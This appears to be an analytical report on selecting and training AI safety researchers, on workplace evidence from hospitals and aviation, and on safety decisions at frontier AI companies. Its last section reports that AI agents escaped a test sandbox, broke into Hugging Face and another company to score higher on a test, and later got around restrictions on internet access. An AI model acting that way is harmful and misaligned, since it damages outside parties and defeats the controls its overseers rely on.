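When the senior researcher re-rated the 60 junior AI safety researchers, their average rating changed by only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were neither too high nor too low overall. Individual ratings changed more, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about nine of the 60 people rose or fell by more than two points.

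The value of r also depends on how widely the ratings in each set varied. It would be 0.06 if both sets had a standard deviation of 1 point, and 0.77 if both had a standard deviation of 2 points. The researcher was also recalling first impressions in hindsight, and people tend to remember their first impressions as more accurate than they were.

MATS (2026) published a more systematic set of 31 analyses of its own admissions. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* relates information from the applications, including education and reviewers' scores, to mentors' later ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. This information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS summarizes this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.

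With so few fellows and up to nine pieces of information about each, some of the apparent accuracy must be luck. If the analyses used all the information listed, a standard correction lowers the figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%. The last two correspond to r values of roughly 0.5 and 0.3, similar to those of the better methods that Sackett and colleagues reviewed. Accuracy across all applicants may be higher, because the ratings cover only people MATS accepted.

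No single feature predicted mentors' ratings well in every cohort. In the two later cohorts, the features included reviewers' scores for motivation to work on AI safety. A timed coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards, and MATS recommends giving it less weight or dropping it. This may be premature, because in a group of about 60 fellows, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.35. A test with a much weaker correlation could still be worth using, especially to turn away people who can't program.

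For summer 2026, MATS used an AI model to grade applications for the score that decided who reached the final stage. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares this score with mentors' choices. In the largest track, a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor had ranked scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked applicant 82% of the time. This result is partly circular because low scorers never reached the mentors. Among applicants who did reach them, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% by chance. MATS did the analysis in May 2026, before it had ratings of these fellows' performance, so it could test only whether the score predicted mentors' choices.

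MATS concludes that applications can show who is unlikely to succeed, but that ranking those in the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Mentors who interview applicants or set them work tests may do better. If they don't, the organisers' objection to lotteries is much weaker, because choosing at random among the strongest applicants would lower quality only slightly.

Changing the admissions process also seems to have made little difference. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, and MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* suggests that the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows. Alternatively, mentors may grade fellows against one another, which would keep the average the same even if later cohorts were better.

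MATS's ratings can't show whether the programme is good at choosing people who care about safety. Mentors rate "mission alignment", knowledge of the field, research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in the four ratings. A mentor who admires someone's research tends to rate their commitment highly too.

### Shared worries and uniform thinking

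Critics object that people admitted to programmes because they share a worry will also share blind spots. A safety team recruited this way might examine a model closely for signs of deception but miss an ordinary fraud risk, or dismiss evidence that a danger is smaller than the team had thought. Attraction and attrition, described in the theory section, would make the team even more uniform.

A group of advisers who think alike also gives less informative advice. Suppose ten advisers each estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm, and each estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten is typically wrong by about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because everyone took the same course and read the same papers, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points. A hundred such advisers would be barely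 more accurate than ten, but a chief executive who heard all of them agree might feel much more certain.

MATS tries to keep some variety by consulting experts with a range of perspectives when it chooses mentors, according to *MATS mentor selection*. But the range lies within the field of existential safety, so it includes people who disagree about which research will help but few who think the danger is exaggerated. MATS also separates the staff who support fellows from those who evaluate them, according to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, so fellows can raise problems that they would not take to their mentors. This may make disagreement safer, though it doesn't affect who is admitted.

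Supporters can reply that programmes could select for judgement instead of opinion. Applicants could do the exercise suggested earlier for evaluating courses, in which people analyse an ambiguous test report and markers with opposing views assess their analysis. They might also have to set out the best case for releasing the model and the best case for delaying it. An applicant can't do well on this exercise just by sounding worried. It is also a work sample, and scores on work samples correlate with job performance at an average of r = 0.33.

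An organiser who selects purely for judgement has to accept people who weigh the evidence well and conclude that most models should be released. A donor who wants to slow AI down may not want to fund these people, but a donor who wants better decisions should be willing to, unless they are already sure which decisions are better.

The objection about uniform thinking also applies less to some organisations than to others. In a company where most staff are eager to launch, someone who worries about disaster adds a different view, even if everyone else on their fellowship shared it. The danger is greater in a small government institute that hires most of its staff from the same few programmes, because there may be nobody left to question their shared assumptions.

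## Workplace studies: when training changes how an organisation behaves

A careful person who gets the right job still has to act carefully in it, whether a programme trained them or only selected them. Psychologists call this step transfer of training, which means using what one learned on a course in the work it was meant to improve. Someone can do well on every test and still not apply what they learned at work, because they forget it, never get a chance to use it or have a manager who wants something else.

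In 1988, the management researchers Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford argued that whether people use their training at work depends on the workplace as well as on the trainee and the course. Blume, Ford and colleagues combined 89 studies in 2010 and found that people who were able, conscientious and motivated used their training more, as did those whose managers and colleagues supported them. Some of these links are probably weaker than they appeared, because many studies asked trainees about their workplace and their use of the training in the same questionnaire.

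*Enhancing Teamwork and Patient Safety Through TeamSTEPPS®*, a review of research on a teamwork course, describes two hospital projects that illustrate the difference between learning from a course and applying it at work. In one, staff watched videos of emergencies and then said they felt more confident and intended to use the course's methods. In the other, the leaders of a surgical unit taught the course themselves, using simulations. Six months later, the unit had started daily meetings between its different professions, which can keep a lesson in use after people have forgotten most of the course. The leaders held a follow-up session eleven months after the first training.

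### Team training in veterans' hospitals

Some of the strongest evidence that training can change an organisation's results comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. From 2006 it trained surgical teams to challenge one another when they noticed a risk, and to hold a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. Over the following year, the trainers coached each team in four telephone interviews.

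The administration introduced the programme over two years, so evaluators could compare trained hospitals with those still waiting for training. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) covers 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at the 34 untrained ones, though the smaller fall could easily have been due to chance.

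After adjustment for how risky the operations were, deaths fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations at the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 at the others. If the training caused the extra fall, it prevented 2 deaths per 1,000 operations.

However, the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate and might have improved anyway, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one. Neily and colleagues therefore compared hospitals with similar starting points, and still found that the death rate fell about 50% more at the trained ones. Each additional quarter in the programme was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, which is consistent with teams gradually changing their habits. But regional directors had scheduled training according to how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that had been in the programme longest may also have been the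 best organised. The evaluators worked for the administration that ran the programme, but the people who collected the data on deaths did not know what the study was testing.

Young-Xu, Neily and Mills found that surgical complications had also fallen (*Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, 2011).

Staff reported that one team learned during a briefing that its patient was taking a drug that prevents clotting, and that other teams found they needed extra equipment or implants. Solving these problems required someone to mention them in time rather than unusual courage or moral insight, and the briefing gave everyone a chance to speak. An AI company could similarly open its launch meetings by asking each tester to name any result they could not explain.

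### A checklist without the training

In 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often their surgical teams used a safety checklist. An international study had found that the share of surgical patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the checklists were introduced. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have had a modest benefit, but not one as large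 as the international study had found.

| | Veterans' hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| What hospitals had to do | Train teams, hold briefings and debriefings | Report how often they used a checklist |
| Training | One day together, then a year of coaching | No formal team training required, though 97 hospitals ran some programme of their own |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations beforehand | 17 | 7 |
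| Period studied after the start | About a year | Fourth to sixth month |
| Comparison group | 34 untrained hospitals | None |

Urbach thought one problem might be that Ontario had made checklists compulsory without persuading hospitals of their value, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. But the veterans' programme was also compulsory from January 2007, so compulsion alone can't explain the difference. The authorities' different requirements are a more likely explanation. Ontario's hospitals could satisfy the ministry by reporting a completed form, whereas the veterans' hospitals had to get people talking to one another, and a coach rang every few months to ask how it was going.

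Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the first months and at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist headlined its summary of the editorial *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, but Urbach and colleagues point out that selection bias probably explains much of that pattern. For example, staff may skip the form in the most desperate emergencies.

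South Carolina combined the checklist with a programme to change how teams behaved. Hospitals joined voluntarily, and each formed a leadership group of clinicians and executives, according to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that deaths fell at the hospitals that completed the programme but not in the rest of the state. The hospitals that volunteered and finished may have been improving anyway.

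The benefits of team training can also fade. The systematic review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a study in which the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after the training but was back up to 1.5% a year later. Of the three studies in the review that measured deaths, only one assigned training at random. In that trial, deaths fell in both groups with no significant difference between them, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or some harm. The main evidence for team training therefore comes from the veterans' hospitals, where training was not randomly assigned.

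The contrast between Ontario and the veterans' hospitals suggests that safety forms alone may not make AI companies safer. If a law or company policy required someone to confirm that a model had passed its tests, the confirmation rate could reach 100% without anyone discussing a doubtful result.

### Crew training in aviation

The veterans' programme borrowed its methods from crew resource management, training that airlines developed after accidents in which junior officers had noticed a problem but failed to get the captain to act. The training teaches crews to share information, question one another's decisions and divide up the work in an emergency. A junior tester who disagrees with the head of a product team is in a similar position, but usually has days rather than minutes to make the case.

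Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as the trainers wanted. In the 28 later accounts they reviewed in 2006, participants still liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. Neither review could establish whether the training had made flying safer.

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether training prevents them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in a million ends in a serious accident and that training halves the risk. Researchers would need about 50 million flights with untrained crews and another 50 million with trained crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would take 200 years to fly that many. Pooling data from many airlines would shorten the wait, but aircraft, air traffic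 control and weather forecasting would all improve in the meantime.

Safety training is easier to study in surgery than in aviation because deaths are far more common. Severe accidents caused by AI models would probably be rare, like plane crashes, so evaluators would have to judge safety training by its effect on behaviour, such as whether testers report problems. The aviation studies suggest that training can change such behaviour, at least for people who work in small crews with clear roles and practise in simulators.

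### Training compared with responsibility

Even good training may achieve little if nobody has the job of following it up. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared training with assigning that responsibility in a 2006 study of diversity programmes at 708 private workplaces in the United States. They combined the workplaces' reports to the federal government from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted each programme. They examined how the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management had changed.

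Diversity training for managers was among the least effective measures, along with rating managers on diversity in their appraisals. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer assigned responsibility for the result, through a dedicated member of staff, a committee or a plan with goals. Training also worked better in organisations that had taken one of these steps.

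Employers chose their own programmes, so those that appointed someone to be responsible for diversity may already have been more serious about change. Tracking the same workplaces over many years controls for lasting differences between them, but not for a sudden change in what their leaders wanted. The outcome was also easier to measure, because a diversity officer can compare this year's managers with last year's, but a head of AI safety has no agreed measure of how careful the company has become.

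Still, the study suggests that a company that sends twenty managers on a safety course should also decide who will check whether they use what they learned. That person needs some power over the result, and research on technology companies shows what can happen without it.

### AI ethics staff without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews by the lead researcher, mainly with current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Many worked on fairness in products rather than catastrophic risk. Four interviewees worked on machine learning without an ethics role and described how they saw the ethics staff. The companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees.

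Product teams usually told the ethics staff they were happy to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and their own leaders judged them on launches. When a recommendation threatened the launch date, the team might agree with it and still say there was no time. One former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem got in the way of a launch.

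Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Some requests required collecting new data or relabelling old data, and nobody had budgeted for either. The interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. Most could not order changes, so they relied on persuasion. One tried to identify the most influential person on each team. Another avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help the team make a better product.

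The way organisations measured success also caused problems. One interviewee had worked on slowing the spread of content on a platform that earned money from its users' attention. His team had to show that slowing the spread would lose the platform less money than leaving it alone, and he never saw evidence that strong while he worked there. But managers could see any fall in use immediately. A safety researcher who wants to delay a model's release may face the same imbalance when a precise estimate of lost sales is weighed against a disputed chance of harm.

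Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. One interviewee had three bosses in a three-month internship. Companies may also dissolve an ethics team. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Microsoft did this with one of its teams and said it had moved individual staff into product groups.

The staff who raised concerns bore much of the risk. One had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to have to expose a problem near a launch one day, without protection. He said ethics staff had to tell teams to cancel a product even though they were often too junior to make that decision. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for women and members of ethnic minorities, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google had been in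 the news.

A small minority of interviewees described a more formal process. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any use classed as sensitive. They mostly liked this process because getting a concern addressed no longer depended on being friends with the product manager.

The sample is probably skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often citing confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. But the researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. This informal check suggests that some of these teams had very little reach.

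### What happened to engineers who objected

Engineers outside ethics teams also object to projects. Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly experienced software engineers, about their ethical concerns at work, and interviewed 21 of them (*It's about power*, 2023). The concerns included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time, and many were contractors or worked for firms outside the technology industry.

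Some of their stories show how differently an objection can end:

| Concern | What happened |
|---|---|
| An error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| Rounded map coordinates that could deny people insurance | The client refused a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| An app that tracked workers on their own phones | The manager sympathised but rejected a fix as too much work |
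| A rushed update to hospital software | The engineer refused to do it, and managers reconsidered whether it was necessary |
| Software for identifying people by their faces | A researcher argued that the team was too small, and it switched to checking whether two pictures matched |

The crane engineer succeeded easily because recent accidents had already made everyone nervous and the company wanted accurate simulations. The researcher who worried about face identification persuaded the company to change its product by arguing about staff numbers, so it didn't have to accept his ethical objection. Objections to a firm's whole business achieved nothing. An engineer at a payday lender said that raising one would amount to asking the founders to close the company.

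Resignation had mixed results. Some engineers heard that the company had hired a replacement. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left, and another engineer thought his departure had probably ended a project because nobody else there could have finished it. The replacement chance in the theory section's formula matters when a careful person leaves as well as when they arrive.

Objecting harmed the engineers' finances and health. One said he was so distressed that he vomited in the car park before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after his concerns had failed to change anything. In the aid sector, a director told an interviewee that his career there was more or less over. People with savings or family support found it easier to act, and one could afford to because he had life insurance money from his father's death. Engineers on employer-sponsored visas could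 lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs.

Some engineers spoke up because they trusted their managers, but others found it harder to challenge a friendly boss. One engineer said that working from home had made it easier to object because he cared less about what his manager thought of him.

Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics teaching should do more than help people notice problems, since these engineers had noticed problems on their own but lacked the power to fix them. However, the study recruited people who already had concerns, so it can't show how many of their colleagues had noticed nothing or how often objections succeed in general.

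A larger survey suggests that silence is common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. A course that makes developers better at recognising harm might only increase the number who regret their work.

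### Safety culture in AI companies

No published study seems to measure how often staff at frontier AI companies raise safety concerns and what happens next. Recent work examines why they might keep quiet and what their employers promise them.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers having outside reviewers check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Staff might hide problems from the reviewers, especially if everyone gains when the company releases a model or its market value rises. Someone who reports a problem may then cost their colleagues money as well as themselves. Staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may also not know what they are allowed to tell a reviewer.

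The paper recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements cover. It also suggests bonuses for following the rules and penalties for breaking them. No one appears to have tested these proposals in an AI company, and the bonuses could backfire, because staff who would lose money if a reviewer found a breach have a new reason to conceal one.

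*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' written safety policies, including their promises about culture. It gives xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, because the company's policy allows anonymous reports and promises protection from retaliation but contains few details. xAI gets 50% for risk culture. Its policy mentions surveying employees about future developments in AI, but the evaluators wanted further measures, such as training.

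These grades measure documents, so they have the same weakness as Ontario's compliance figures. A company could earn a high mark by adding a paragraph about whistleblowers, even if no one ever reported a concern. To find out whether the promises work, an evaluator would need to know how many reports staff made, how managers responded, and whether those who reported were still employed and getting promoted a year later.

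### What trained people need from their employer

The clearest difference between the veterans' hospitals and the technology companies was how much regular work their leaders gave up for the programmes. A senior official ordered every hospital that did major surgery to take part, and each one lost a day of operations while its teams trained. Leaders at the technology companies approved ethics teams but often did not give them the staff or the time in the schedule to do the work. An AI company's support for safety training is therefore easier to judge by whether the company moves a deadline to make room for it than by what its chief executive says about safety.

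There is less evidence on authority to stop work. The surgical teams learned to challenge one another, but Neily and colleagues did not separately test a right to halt an operation. The hospital software engineer got managers to reconsider a rushed update, but he had no formal right to stop it and had to risk his job. The ethics staff with a mandatory review process come closest to having such authority, but there were too few of them to tell whether their products became safer. A formal right to delay a launch would probably help, partly because a reviewer who uses it is doing their job rather than defying their manager. It could also lead a nervous reviewer to block harmless models, so someone else should be able to examine the decision.

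Protecting people who raise concerns matters more where doing so is rare. A nurse who raises a concern at every briefing is following a routine, but a tester who does it once, the night before a launch, stands out. Making objections routine may protect people better than a whistleblower policy they use only in a crisis. But a routine can't protect someone whose employer wants to ignore the concern, and that person may need a regulator or a court.

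The surgical teams got feedback on whether their new habits were working, because they discussed each operation afterwards and a coach asked about progress during the year. AI testers could get similar feedback if the company reviewed each warning after a release and recorded whether users had run into the predicted problem. They would learn least about the most serious risks, because a warning about a disaster that has not happened yet is neither confirmed nor refuted.

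A trial could separate the effects of training and authority, which the existing studies mix together. Companies could randomly assign their testing teams to get training, a written right to delay a release by a week, both or neither. Observers would then need to watch what people did instead of asking them. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome* (Morgan, Hadi and colleagues, 2015), a study of aviation-style training at a UK hospital, two trained observers watched 72 operations from start to finish. Observers at launch meetings could record who raised a problem, who answered and whether anything changed. If trained teams raised more problems but only teams with the right to delay got them fixed, companies would know that training alone was not enough.

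## What happened when safety-minded people worked in AI companies

Several senior people at frontier AI companies say openly that their technology could kill everyone, so these companies' decisions are more direct evidence than anything from hospitals or police forces. Reports of individual cases can show that careful staff are able to change a decision and how they do it, but not how often this happens, because the news covers researchers who resign in public and misses testers who quietly talk a manager out of a launch. No one has traced the decisions described below to a course or fellowship, so they are evidence about safety-minded people regardless of how those people came by their views.

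### The argument over joining

Few fellowship alumni seem to take jobs building frontier models, but people in the field disagree about whether anyone who fears AI should take any job at the companies that build them.

One reason to join an AI company is access to frontier technology. *The Checklist*, an essay written from Anthropic's point of view, argues that safety work depends largely on this access. For example, a researcher needs a new model to find out whether it deceives its testers. On this argument, a company that runs short of computing power or misses a technical breakthrough loses most of its chance to contribute to safety, so it has to stay near the frontier, subject to strict safety rules.

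Another reason is that people inside a company can influence how carefully it trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on both. His strategy, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its competitors copy it.

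When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. If he is right, safety-minded engineers can influence a company by turning down its job offers, an effect that the theory section's formula leaves out. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, and points out that a company could set a good example without being in the lead.

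Critics of joining AI companies answer that safety-minded staff speed up the technology they fear. Shaya Zarkesh's career, as he describes it in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), fits this criticism. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, partly because he believed its people understood the dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. His work then helped make the company's models more capable, first through research on training models to operate computers and later through leading a team that built research infrastructure.

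Zarkesh now thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race considerably by advancing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and through distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the output of Anthropic's. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast the others would have moved without Anthropic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI, and its estimate does not cover Anthropic's effect on other developers' speed.

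Employing people who worry about safety may also make a company look more responsible. It can point to well-known safety researchers when it talks to customers, officials and recruits. The company deserves the trust this brings if its practices are good, but otherwise the researchers make it look safer than it is.

Perhaps the most troubling objection is that people absorb their employer's views. Zarkesh explains how this could happen to well-meaning staff. If they believe their company will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to give up safety commitments that would slow it down. They also have a motive to think badly of the competitors, because a kinder view would weaken the case for racing against them. Zarkesh says he did not realize how much his own reasoning was motivated until he had left.

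People who work at AI companies do not seem to stop worrying. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). But someone can stay as worried as they were on their first day and still come to believe that their employer has to build advanced AI before its competitors do. A selection process that measured only how worried people are would miss this change in belief.

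### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used its strongest power when four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

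It is unclear how much concern about safety drove OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman, though people sometimes describe them as safety-minded directors trying to stop a reckless company. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other complaints.

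Whatever the directors' reasons, their formal authority gave them little power once the staff and the main investor could take the company's value elsewhere. A programme that placed a careful person on such a board would raise *q*, the share of recruits with real influence, by less than the person's title suggests. The employees' threat to leave also shows that collective action by staff does not always favour caution.

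OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power, but executives, not the team's leaders, decided who could use it. The company set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than humans, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was without OpenAI's own figures.

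The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Leike moved to Anthropic, a competitor, to continue similar research.

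### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. A new version of the policy then removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

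Under earlier versions of the policy, the board had to approve such changes. So people with a strong public commitment to safety gave up one of the clearest safety promises in the industry. Anthropic argued, as critics of leadership training do, that a careful company that stops by itself leaves less careful ones in front. Amodei and his colleagues may have been right, and if so, dropping the pledge was a sensible response to a bad situation. Zarkesh sees the decision as one step in a longer drift. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

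Outsiders don't know how many employees objected or whether any director voted against the change. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in the same month. In a letter quoted by Global News, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". But his departure is weak evidence about this decision, because he resigned before the new policy took effect and also gave other reasons, including a wish to write and study poetry.

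### From the attack on Hugging Face to a delayed model

The decisions of the following months came close together, so their order matters for any claim about what caused them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| 28 July | AI company staff publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused one kind of training for two weeks |
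| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model more powerful than any it has released |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Altman agrees |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
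| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay to Anthropic's next model |

OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped the locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies to score higher on the test. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

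The first pause was short, and OpenAI followed it with a larger model. The company paused again in September after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The report about GPT-6.1 Astra came days later. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its permissions.

This case is the most like the invented release decision at the start of the report. Testers found a worrying result, it reached people with the authority to act on it, and they withheld the model despite strong competition. OpenAI has therefore shown that a frontier company can do this. It has not disclosed who recommended withholding the model, whether anyone argued for releasing it with restrictions, or how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch, and its executives might have released a model with the same result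 a year earlier.

Many employees of the two companies have since stopped believing that the most powerful internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some employees suggested keeping future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model is not safe merely because it stays internal. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the agents did the damage during a test. Someone who can veto a launch but has no say over training and testing may act too late to prevent that kind of harm.

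Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. He said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on safety was still unsatisfactory in January.

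Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Despite his criticism, Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for the delay and for moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Neither step required the abandoned pledge. But Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and nobody outside the company can check whether the model would have been ready to train in November anyway.

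### The staff letter

"Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. A copy of the signatory list made on the day of publication contains 1,134 people, 267 of whom signed anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026). By early August there were 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026).

The final number is about three and a half times Olson's estimate of the safety staff at four leading companies, so many signatories probably work on other things. It is only about 12% of the total employees in that estimate, and the true share is lower because people at Meta and elsewhere also signed. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,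 who would have some influence over his company even if he hadn't signed.

OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company accepted that the world may at some point need to control the rate of AI progress and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, but the statement committed it to very little. Anthropic's position became clearer in September, when Amodei proposed that companies permanently admit outside evaluators, agree on common limits and seek international cooperation.

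By late November, OpenAI had gone further by publishing its chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, along with its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Zarkesh calls these figures some of the most closely guarded information in the industry and regards publishing them as an act of good faith, since competitors had not promised to do the same. He also warns that OpenAI may favour limits based on this measure because they would suit its competitive position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

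A letter signed by staff at several companies may affect a race in a way that a memo to one's own manager cannot. Staff at Google and OpenAI made this point earlier in 2026, when they accused the US government of pressing AI companies to relax limits on military use by making each fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes them: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." In the racing model, a promise to be careful is hard to keep partly because each team expects the others to break theirs. Hundreds of named signatures from competitors' staff give a chief executive some reason to expect support for restraint at those companies.

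Letters that ask a company to give something up can fail completely. In April 2026, about 600 Google employees petitioned their leaders to stay out of classified military work. Google still made an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote after resigning that senior managers had insisted there would be no such deal, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google replied that its review process is consistent and that it protects employees who raise concerns. The petition had fewer signatures than "Pacing the Frontier" and came from one company, but the larger difference is probably that it asked Google to forgo a contract.

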